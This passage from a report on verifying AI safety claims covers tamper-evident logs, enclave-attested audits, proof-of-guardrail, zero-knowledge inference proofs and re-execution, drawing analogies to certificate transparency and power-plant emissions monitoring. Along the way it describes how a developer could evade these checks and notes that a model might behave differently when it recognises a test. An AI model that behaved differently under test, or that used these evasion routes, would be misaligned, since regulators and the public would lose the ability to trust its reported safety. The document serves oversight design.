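In a later, less encouraging case, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by a public Cloudflare service, between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them for about 18 months, even though it runs such logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's alerts didn't cover numerical addresses, that it couldn't filter out the many legitimate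 certificates well enough, and that it had therefore left alerts off for some of its domains. When outsiders noticed the certificates, Cloudflare mishandled two of their reports before acting on a third. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Most of the software that connects to this service doesn't insist on logged certificates, so Fina could have left its certificates out of the logs. Browser makers have been closing this gap. Since June 2026, DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, has logged all its public certificates, including test ones, because Chrome's rules require it. AI regulators could likewise refuse to count any safety result that has no log receipt.

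Logs break fairly often, almost always by accident. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent checkpoints, which a dishonest operator keeping two versions of a log would also produce, but Ayer traces these to configuration mistakes and a botched recovery. In 2021, a single bit flipped in a log of more than 65 million entries, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log, because that would have required finding different data with the same hash. Websites kept working because browsers already required receipts from several logs, as Ayer explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). A safety regulator should likewise require at least two logs, and should not assume that a broken one means fraud.

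Ayer's own monitoring software caught the flipped bit. Ayer also found missing data in a new Cloudflare log in July 2025, according to the mailing-list thread *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, begun by Valenta (2025). Anyone can check these logs, but in practice detecting problems seems to depend largely on the few people who do.

### Austrian tills and Danish betting

Austria uses hash chains against tax fraud. Since April 2017, businesses with more than €15,000 in annual turnover, at least €7,500 of it in cash, have needed tamper-proof tills, according to VATupdate (2025). Each sale's signature covers part of the previous sale's signature, or the till's identification number for the first sale, as the Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Security Device in Cash Registers* explains. The signature also covers a sequence number, the time, the amounts and an encrypted running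 total of sales, according to RetailForce's *Features Requirements for a cash register*.

The till prints the signature in a QR code on the receipt, so customers hold part of the chain as evidence outside the shop. If the shop deleted a sale and rebuilt its records, the new signatures would no longer match those on customers' receipts. AI companies could similarly give customers a signed receipt for each request.

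Denmark's system for online gambling is closer to what an AI regulator would need. According to the Danish Gambling Authority's *Information regarding SAFE*, each operator records its bets in a standard format in its own data store, called SAFE, and gives the regulator a username and password for it. An operator could still edit the data before the regulator logged in, so Denmark uses a second system, Tamper Token, to expose such edits. The operator gets a digital token from this system, uses it to calculate a code from the stored files, and sends the code back. If anyone edits a file later, it no longer matches the code.

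The company keeps the detailed records, and the regulator keeps a small code that reveals changes to them, which would suit AI logs full of private conversations. The Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* described the scheme in 2012, and the Danish Gambling Authority (2025) still included SAFE in its updated requirements.

Neither country appears to have published figures on how much fraud these systems have exposed, so it's hard to say how well they work. They share a weakness with transactions that are never recorded. If nobody rings up a cash sale, or a bet never reaches SAFE, the remaining records show no sign of the omission.

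### A general format for signed statements

Certificate logs accept only certificates, but the IETF has been developing a general version called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement on any subject and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to a log, and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

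An AI company could register the share of requests its model refuses each week this way. If the data were too sensitive to send, it could register only a hash of them. The service must also record its admission rules in the log so that an auditor can check whether the service followed them.

The IETF published this architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its formal standards, but the rest is unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the specification for connecting software to a transparency service was being edited for publication in late November, and a specification for one type of receipt was due for review on December 17. The page also lists 39 related documents, many about AI agents. Most are proposals by individuals, which the IETF has not endorsed.

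One of these proposals is about refusals. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, was responding to an incident in January 2026, when xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while the company maintained that its moderation was working. Under the proposal, an AI system would log each request before any safety check begins, so that the company couldn't wait for the outcome before deciding whether to log it. Every request must then have exactly one outcome:

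requests = refusals + answers + errors

If a company logs 100,000 requests, 3,000 refusals, 96,800 answers and 100 errors, an auditor can see that 100 outcomes are missing and ask what happened to them. The log would hold only a hash of each request, so the company would have to keep the text elsewhere to let anyone check whether a refusal was justified.

Kamimura acknowledges that the sum still balances if a company never logs a request, that there are no known outside implementations, and that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted such records as evidence.

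### False entries and missing ones

A log can work perfectly and still preserve a number that was wrong when the company entered it. If a classifier misses disguised requests, as in the earlier example, the company will report an inflated refusal share, and the signatures, receipts and witnesses will confirm only that it reported that figure. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer." Someone has to test the classifier itself, much as power stations calibrate their emissions monitors.

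A log also can't show an event that nobody entered. Hardware can help by signing a record of which program ran, but Kamimura notes that this doesn't prove that every request reached the program. Several simpler measures make omissions harder to hide.

If requests are numbered in sequence, a jump in the log from request 4,416 to request 4,418 shows that one is missing. This works only if the company's outer servers assign the numbers as requests arrive, because a request that never gets a number leaves no gap.

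Heartbeats are short signed records that the logging system sends at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. A system that sends one a minute should produce 1,440 a day. If only 1,260 arrive, three hours of heartbeats are missing, and the regulator knows not to treat those hours as free of incidents.

The most useful check is probably to compare the log with a second source that the company has other reasons to keep accurate, such as billing records. A company wants to charge for every request, and its customers complain if it charges for too many. If the company billed for 10 million requests in a week but its safety log contains 9.7 million, it has to explain the missing 300,000. Billing records don't cover free users or the company's internal use, so checking those would require another source, such as records of computing time.

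Even where billing data exists, its request total has to match the log's very closely. If a model receives 10 million requests a week, a 0.1% difference leaves room for 10,000 unlogged requests. If about 4,000 of that week's requests are harmful, all of them could be missing from the log.

A regulator can look for omitted records by sending harmful requests from ordinary accounts and demanding an inclusion proof for each. If the company leaves out 5% of such requests at random, the chance that 100 test requests all appear in the log is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A company that leaves out only the requests its model wrongly answered is harder to catch, because a test request can reveal the omission only if it gets past the safeguards.

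## Proving that a reported evaluation was run on the deployed model

A log receipt proves that a company had reported a score by a certain date. It doesn't prove that the company ran the test, or that the model it tested is the one its customers now use. Take the attack success rate defined earlier, in which 60 of 2,000 attacks got past a model's safeguards. A regulator who wants to rely on that 3% needs evidence for two claims:

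- The test claim: this test, run on this model, gave this score.
- The serving claim: this same model now answers users.

A company could falsify a reported evaluation by inventing the number or running an easier test. Even after an honest test, the deployed model can come to differ from the tested one, because companies compress models to save money, retrain them and change their hidden instructions. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could alter its model's answers for just one political party or a single person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

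A regulator could check the reported result directly if the company shared its model and the auditor shared its test, but neither wants to. The weights are the company's most valuable secret, and a company that saw the auditor's questions could train its model to pass them. A practical proof therefore has to keep both the weights and the questions secret.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

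A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprints and passwords. The operator of an ordinary rented server can read everything in its memory. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a processor with an enclave typically encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that no software on the machine can read.

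Remote attestation is the hardware attestation described earlier, in which a chip signs a record of the software it ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the general procedure, which for a safety test would go like this:

1. The processor hashes the testing program as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The program runs the test on the company's secret model and produces a score.
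3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the test and the score. It uses a key that the chip's maker or the cloud provider has certified.
4. The regulator checks the signature, then compares the measurement with one it has calculated from the program's published source code.

In symbols, where f is the program, x the test, s the secret model, r the score and m the measurement:

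r = f(x, s)

signed statement = m and Hash(x, r)

The signed statement doesn't include the secret model s. This keeps the model private, but it also means the company could have loaded any model. The testing program therefore also has to hash the model and put that hash in the statement.

The comparison in step 4 works only if the regulator can build a byte-for-byte identical program from the source code. According to Gloria Z, most software doesn't allow this yet, because small differences between computers get into the finished program. The usual fallback is to trust a build service such as GitHub's.

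### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete design for proving both claims. It assumes that the company won't share its weights, the auditor will show the test only to the regulator, and everything runs on somebody else's computers. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the protocol then has four stages.

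1. Preparation, which is optional, produces a smaller version of the model. An enclave starts, creates a fresh encryption key and attests to it. The company checks the attestation, encrypts its model with the key and uploads it. The enclave compresses the model, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that the small one came from the large one.
2. For the audit, a new enclave starts. The company uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secret. The enclave runs the test inside a further sandbox, in case the test code or the model is malicious, and releases a single combined score.
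3. The enclave then publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When a user connects, another enclave downloads these statements and loads the model. If the model's hash doesn't match the audited one, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply, with an attestation that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply.

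The audit and publication stages support the claim that the model was tested, and the last stage supports the claim that the same model is being served to users. A user who gets a dangerous reply can also take the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

In the paper's pseudocode, the signed data include the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. Somebody could therefore attach a better score to a genuine signature. The pseudocode needs fixing before anyone builds the system, and the paper's text makes clear that the attestation should cover the score too.

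The preparation stage is weaker than the others because it lets a company audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, on the argument that the compressed model is a valid approximation of the full one. The signature proves that the compressed model came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to about 4 and ran it in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies. They then repeated the tests outside the enclave, on two ordinary CPU set-ups and on a GPU running the uncompressed model.

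| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 8 CPU cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to reference (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
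| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core CPU, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from doing without a GPU rather than from the enclave itself. The paper's introduction is easy to misread because it puts the cost at 2.2 times that of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU.

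The extra cost is small for a one-off test. If each of the 2,000 attacks in the earlier example produced a 256-token reply, the enclave would take a little over three days and cost about $30, compared with 42 minutes and 61 cents on the GPU. The serving claim would cost much more to prove this way, because every reply to every user has to come from an enclave.

The results also show why a regulator should accept only tests of the exact version on sale, not of a compressed stand-in. The enclave's model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the GPU's, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to numerical precision and the amount of text the model could take in. The toxicity rates were close, but the test was too small to detect anything but a large change in safety, because the 2.4% rate represents only 12 replies out of 500 and has a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.7%.

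### Enclaves on GPUs

When Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, Nvidia's H100 GPU already supported confidential computing, which means running work inside enclaves. They noted that the H100 couldn't extend an enclave across several GPUs, which the largest models need. They expected that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Commercial products have since used the idea on AI chips. According to Gloria Z, an H100 has its own identity and attestation, and the main processor can combine that attestation with its own so that a customer receives both at once. The two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. Google published a design in November 2025 for a private AI service that runs on Google's own AI chips, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. In that design, a server receives its credentials only after Google has checked its attestation.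 Anthropic published an early design in June 2025, but called it a research sketch and did not promise to deploy it.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) reports 99% of normal throughput for a design that combines attested H100s with occasional mathematical proofs, but only in simulations.

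### Audits with several parties

A real audit may involve a developer, an auditor, a regulator and a cloud company, each with information it wants to keep confidential. Researchers have so far designed a new protocol for each combination. *Cove*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead offers standard steps that the parties can combine. For example, one enclave could test a model and a later one could serve only models with that test's attestation. Its developers have published working code for Intel's enclaves and demonstrated a confidential benchmark from start to finish. The more ambitious uses they describe, such as two parties verifying the capabilities of each other's models, are still only designs.

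Putting every party's data in one enclave creates a risk that the auditor's code will copy the company's weights. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its list of agreed programs and datasets doesn't include rules for how data may move between them. The 2cVM design lets the parties verify such rules. An AI company would probably insist on something similar before it let an outsider's code run in the same enclave as its weights.

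### Proving that a safeguard ran

A regulator may also want to know whether a company's safeguards are switched on. Jin and colleagues built a system called proof-of-guardrail to check this. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and outputs. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in an enclave, where the processor measures it, and then loads the private agent behind it. Users can ask for an attestation that the guardrail ran on a particular reply.

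The researchers tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They tampered with the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply in 210 trials, and the checks caught every one. The enclave made the guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower, and producing each attestation added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as the cheapest one that could run the agent, but the prices were only about 19 cents and 1 cent an hour.

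The server was cheap partly because the language models ran on outside services. GPT-5.1 wrote the replies, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether messages were safe. The attestation can show that the program contacted the right service, but users still have to trust the company running that service to use the model it advertises.

A guardrail can also run correctly but miss many unsafe messages. In the experiments, Llama Guard caught only 54% of them, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

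For the weekly refusal share, the same technique could prove that the agreed classifier and counting program processed each request. The count would still omit the 1,000 disguised requests that the classifier missed in the earlier example.

### An auditor in a box

The methods described so far suit questions that someone can write as a fixed program. Other questions, such as whether a company trained a model on data it had promised not to use, require reading. One proposal, called an "auditor in a box", is to run an open language model inside an enclave, where it answers agreed questions about private data.

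The company and the auditor sign a plan that fixes the data, the instructions to the model and the form of the answer. The company encrypts its records so that only the box can read them. The box then carries out the plan and releases the answer, which might be a single yes or no each week. Even a badly designed plan would then leak only one bit of information from the records per week.

This would fit automated reporting well, because a regulator could ask every Monday whether the company had changed its model's hidden instructions since the last audit. But the box can check only the records it receives, so the company could keep incriminating ones elsewhere. To address this, the proposal has a human auditor with broad access set up the questions inside the company and return periodically to check that the box is still connected to the real systems.

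The model in the box will also make mistakes. A wrongly flagged company could appeal by supplying more context or proposing another question for the box to answer. Deliberate deception is harder to deal with because both sides can download the same open model, so the company can experiment in private until it finds text that fools the model. Choosing at random among several models would make this harder. A working demonstration exists, but it lets anyone sign in as either party, so it isn't yet safe for real secrets.

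### Should a regulator rely on the chips?

The best argument for enclaves is that companies already have commercial reasons to build them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to convince customers that the company can't read their data. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could request much the same attestation that a customer's app already checks, so regulators wouldn't have to persuade companies to build a separate system at a loss. Enclaves also let a regulator confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that every request passed through a safety filter.

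The first argument against hardware attestation is that it requires trusting the chip's maker. Anyone who holds the maker's signing keys can, in principle, produce a valid attestation for any program without owning a chip. The designs and factories are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check for mistakes or back doors. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also creates more places where secrets could leak.

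Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to stop dishonest software on a shared machine. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and noze reports that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the H100 is meant to withstand. A cloud customer can accept this risk because the data centre has guards. A regulator can't rely on those guards when the company under inspection owns the data centre, because they work for the company.

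A third weakness is incomplete measurement, which requires no attack on the chip. An attestation covers only what the processor measured. If the measurement leaves out a settings file, the company can edit that file to change the system's behaviour without changing the hash. For an AI model, the omitted part could be the hidden instructions, the safety filter, or the rule that sends some requests to an older model. For example, a hash of Claude Opus 5's weights alone would have been the same for the website and the API, even though the model's safety results differed between them.

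Finally, a company could run the audited model in an enclave for anyone who asks for proof and serve everyone else a cheaper version from another machine. The attestation from the first machine would still be genuine. For a regulator dealing with a domestic company, this is probably a bigger worry than forged keys, because it takes no technical skill. One remedy is for the customer's app to refuse to connect to any server that can't attest that it is running an audited model. The regulator then needs to inspect the app and make sure business customers who connect without it run the same check.

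These objections matter more for some regulators than for others. A company that would lose its licence if caught bribing a chip maker has little reason to try, so enclaves would catch most of the carelessness and quiet corner-cutting that a national regulator is likely to meet. Two rival governments checking on each other would need something stronger than enclaves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The company publishes a commitment to its model, a short value like a hash that commits it to one set of weights without disclosing them. For each reply, it produces a proof that those weights generated the reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust the chip that ran the model.

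Roughly, the company's software turns every step of the calculation into equations. The checker tests random combinations of these equations instead of testing each one separately. If even one equation is false, a random combination will almost certainly fail. The difficulty is the number of equations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) had to commit to about 600 billion numbers for a single text of 16,384 tokens.

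Until recently this made the method impractical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, an older system. As late as March 2026, *NanoZK* measured complete proofs only for miniature versions of a single layer, and estimated the time for a layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Progress since then has been fast. Solberg's system, Sable, proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving 2,000 attacks of that length would take about 51 hours and cost $128, so a proof of an evaluation result is now affordable for a model of this size. Across Sable's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so proving every reply to customers would still require over 40 times the computing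 power.

The score also depends on the grader. If a language model judged the replies, the company would have to prove the grader's calculations too. If people judged the replies, no mathematical proof could cover their judgments.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. With one proof per attack, about ten tests of 2,000 attacks each would reach that number. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

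Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, it processes texts of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the text, so checking a reply takes roughly nine seconds per token. A looser option checks all the tokens of a stored reply. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the company has cut short, while Sable checks where the reply should have ended.

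A start-up called Attestable announced a similar speed in August, 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a 16,000-token text. According to noze, the company had not named its proof method, so outsiders couldn't assess its security.

Sable and FlashProve prove calculations on a modified copy of the model. Ordinary models use fractional numbers, which different machines can round differently, so both systems replace them with whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the standard version 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard exams, neither of which tested safety. If a company proves its score with the whole-number version but serves the ordinary one, the proof doesn't show that the deployed model earned that score.

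Another kind of proof requires less computation because it checks only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds. The checker then inspects one path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds, but errors elsewhere in the network can go undetected, and the proof must include the weights along the path.

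### Running the computation again

The most obvious check is re-execution, which means running a sample of a company's computations again elsewhere to see whether the results match. The regulator, or an auditor it trusts, runs a recorded request through the declared model and compares the output with the company's.

Until recently, checkers had to accept approximate matches, because the same model often gives slightly different numbers on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order a GPU uses depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests it is handling together. A company could make a small change to its model and pass off the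 effects as rounding differences.

The differences are mostly predictable, however. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that several families of open models, run on standard software, produced exactly the same numbers every time as long as five things stayed fixed: the type of GPU, the software versions, the compression format, the way the model was divided among GPUs, and the number of requests in the batch. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per calculation step.

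The checker doesn't need the same GPUs that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that predicted, bit for bit, the results of a 4-billion-weight model on four types of Nvidia GPU. Other researchers have rewritten the GPU software so that batch size doesn't change the results. This made the software about 20% slower in one case, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own version.

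Requiring an exact match gives the regulator a simple pass or fail. But someone outside the team that produced the result has to run the company's secret model, either in an enclave or in a secure room on the company's premises. The company must also record the random numbers used to generate the model's output.

### Capturing the traffic first

Re-execution is only as good as the records it starts from. A company that keeps its own logs could send users one model's replies and log another's. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to capture the evidence on the network cables, in a scheme designed for an agreement between rival powers such as the United States and China. Here the regulator stands in for the inspecting country:

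1. Simple devices on the cables hash all the data that enters and leaves the AI servers. The regulator receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
2. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random. The company has to produce the matching data, along with the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
3. In an isolated area of the company's data centre, computers belonging to each side rerun the requests and check that the model was an approved one.
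4. If the two sides' computers agree, a short result in an agreed format leaves the area. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation starts.

If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, and the parties need a procedure for telling which.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya argues that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The parts that both sides must accept are therefore ones they can inspect under a microscope, such as a joint in a glass fibre that sends the same light to two places.

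This proposal is still a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its faults. The equipment is meant to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The proposal would also need guards, sensors and surprise inspections to ensure that no cable bypassed the equipment. This seems excessive for a national regulator, which could get much of the benefit by having companies deposit hashes of their traffic and then rerunning a random sample.

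Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If the wrong model answers 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the rule of three. If it answers one request in a million, the regulator would need a sample of about three million for the same chance. Sampling would therefore miss the manipulation that worries Forethought, which is aimed at one person or a small group. Catching it would require that the people affected be able to check their own replies.

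### Provable inference

Regulators could use provable inference, which ties each output to a particular set of weights, to check that a reported evaluation was run on the deployed model. It can be done with enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs or re-execution.

Anthropic made this kind of proof a company goal in 2026. In an October update, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* announced a prototype that runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks strict proof is only one way to get enough assurance.

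No other frontier company appears to have come as close to proving the serving claim on real traffic. For now, Anthropic keeps the evidence internal. The roadmap describes the work as protection against theft, sabotage and tampering, and includes no way for regulators or customers to run the check themselves. If Anthropic published a hash of the weights it had tested and let outsiders confirm that replies came from those weights, the same system could support a public claim.

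Another approach needs no cooperation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* shows that the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the model. An outsider without the weights can't practically fake this signature. The company has the weights, though, so the method is better at exposing an impostor than at catching deception by the company. It also requires the probabilities, which chatbot users don't normally see.

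Even perfect provable inference would show the regulator only that the weights that passed the test also produced the user's answer. The company may still have changed the instructions or filters around those weights, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The methods differ in how much of this they cover and in whom the regulator has to trust.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the regulator must trust | Cost | Maturity in December 2026 |
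|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested audits (Attestable Audits, Cove) | A hashed model got this score on a hashed test; Attestable Audits also links it to users' replies | The chip's maker or cloud provider, and whoever reviewed the code | About 48 times a GPU's cost in the CPU prototype; perhaps 5 times on suitable GPUs | Prototypes with small models |
| Proof-of-guardrail | A named safeguard program ran on this reply | The cloud provider, and any outside service the safeguard calls | Replies 25% to 38% slower | Working demonstration |
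| Auditor in a box | An open model gave this answer about the data it received | The chip's maker, the open model, and whoever checks that the data are complete | One run of an open model per question | Insecure demonstration |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model, in whole-number form, produced this output | No chip maker, only the mathematics and the checking software | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model (Sable) | Measured on models of up to 400 billion weights |
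| Re-execution | A recorded output matches the declared model and settings | Whoever reruns it, and the company's records | One extra run per sampled request | Exact matches on standard software |
| Network capture with re-execution | Sampled traffic came from approved models | Each side's own computers, plus guards and inspectors | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware | Working draft |
| Anthropic's inference verification | Outputs came from a specific set of weights | Anthropic | No figure in the roadmap | Internal prototype on live traffic |

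## Calibration, missing data and outside checks in emissions monitoring

Hardware can prove that an agreed grading program ran, but not that it graded correctly. Power plants have had a similar problem for more than thirty years. They own the instruments that measure their pollution, report the readings automatically and save money when the readings are low, so they face much the same temptation as an AI company reporting its own refusal share. Their regulators have one big advantage because sulphur dioxide is a physical substance that anyone with a second instrument can measure again.

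The US monitoring rules, Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations, date from 1993. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote them for the Acid Rain Program, which caps the total sulphur dioxide from power plants and divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. Each year, a plant must hold at least one allowance for every ton it emits. Plants can trade allowances, so a plant saves the price of an allowance for every ton it fails to report. Later trading programmes have adopted the same monitoring, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

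### Testing the instruments

A plant's monitoring system measures the concentration of a pollutant in the smokestack and the flow rate of the gas. A computer combines the two into an hourly emissions figure. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes the tests the system must pass.

Before the readings count, the operator submits a monitoring plan, tests the equipment and applies for certification. Replacing an analyser or moving the sampling probe requires certifying the system again, and regulators have 120 days to review the application. An AI company that installs a new grading model has in effect replaced its analyser, but a 120-day review would be far too slow for companies that update their systems every few weeks.

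Every day the plant runs, the operator calibrates the monitor by feeding it gases of known concentration, one near zero and one much higher. A sulphur dioxide monitor with a span of 500 parts per million (ppm) may be wrong by at most 25 ppm. Once a quarter, the operator repeats this with gases at three concentrations.

The most demanding test compares the plant's monitor with a reference method. Testers bring separate equipment and measure the same stack gas at the same time as the monitor. If the readings differ by no more than roughly 7.5%, the next test is due in a year instead of six months, so a plant with good instruments pays for fewer tests.

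An AI safety metric could have similar tests:

| Emissions monitor | Equivalent for an AI grader |
|---|---|
| Daily check with gases of known concentration | The grader scores conversations that people have already labelled |
| Quarterly check at three concentrations | Separate labelled sets of plain, lightly disguised and heavily disguised requests |
| Reference method, once or twice a year | Outsiders grade a random sample of the same week's traffic |
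| New certification after a change | The new grader passes every test before its figures count |

The reference method matters because calibration can miss serious faults. Calibrating with bottled gas can't show whether the probe is drawing a representative sample from the stack. A grader could likewise score perfectly on the labelled conversations, some of which it may have seen in training, and still miss requests disguised in a new way in real traffic. Only a comparison with real traffic would reveal the 1,000 disguised requests that the classifier missed in the earlier example.

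The reference used for calibration can also be wrong. In 2011 the EPA set up programmes to check the accuracy of calibration gases and the competence of the people who test smokestacks, according to EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*. AI regulators would have a harder job checking their references, because a laboratory can't certify whether a question on pathogens is harmful in the way it can certify the contents of a gas cylinder.

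If a plant misses the deadline for one of these tests and the short grace period that follows, its later readings become invalid, even if the monitor is working properly. The EPA relaxed this rule for six months in 2020, when pandemic restrictions kept testers out of plants.

### Checking the quarterly file

Plants send their hourly records to the EPA electronically every quarter, and the agency publishes them. Each hourly value has a code showing how the plant obtained it, so a reader can tell a measurement from an estimate. The reporting software runs thousands of automatic checks on the files, and EPA staff also audit the data remotely.

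Some of the best checks compare two quantities that should rise and fall together. A power plant's computer divides the flow of gas up the stack by the electricity generated, then compares this ratio with the one from the last reference test. If the flow meter starts reading low, the ratio falls. An AI regulator could similarly check reported figures against billing records.

Regulators also check for leaks, because outside air that seeps into the sampling equipment dilutes the gas and makes every pollutant reading too low. Calibration doesn't necessarily detect this, as Nichols warns in *Control Chart Methodology for Evaluating CEMS Data*. The EPA therefore examines carbon dioxide readings from coal-fired units every quarter, as described in its *Control Chart Methodology for Detecting Under-reported Emissions* (2016). Carbon dioxide should stay fairly constant when a plant runs in the same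 way, so an unexplained drop suggests that air is diluting the sample and that the sulphur dioxide reading is also too low.

A regulator could create a constant like this for AI traffic, which has no natural one. For example, it could send 500 known harmful requests through ordinary accounts every week. If the company's classifier usually detects 450 of them and detections fall to 380, something has gone wrong with the classifier or the logging, even if the reported refusal share is still 95%.

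The American monitors seem to work well. In 2020 the median sulphur dioxide monitor supplied valid data for 99.8% of operating hours, according to EPA (2021). The reference tests from 2017 to 2021 gave better results than the rules require, and accuracy was steady or improving (EPA's *Monitoring Insights*). But these analyses use data that the plants submitted, so they are better evidence that the equipment is reliable than that the operators are honest.

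### What a plant reports when its monitor is down

Part 75 requires an emissions figure for every hour in which a plant burns fuel. If the monitor fails and the plant has no valid backup reading, its computer fills the gap with a substitute. The substitute depends on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability:

availability = operating hours with valid data ÷ all operating hours × 100

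The calculation covers the last 8,760 operating hours, which is a year for a plant that never stops.

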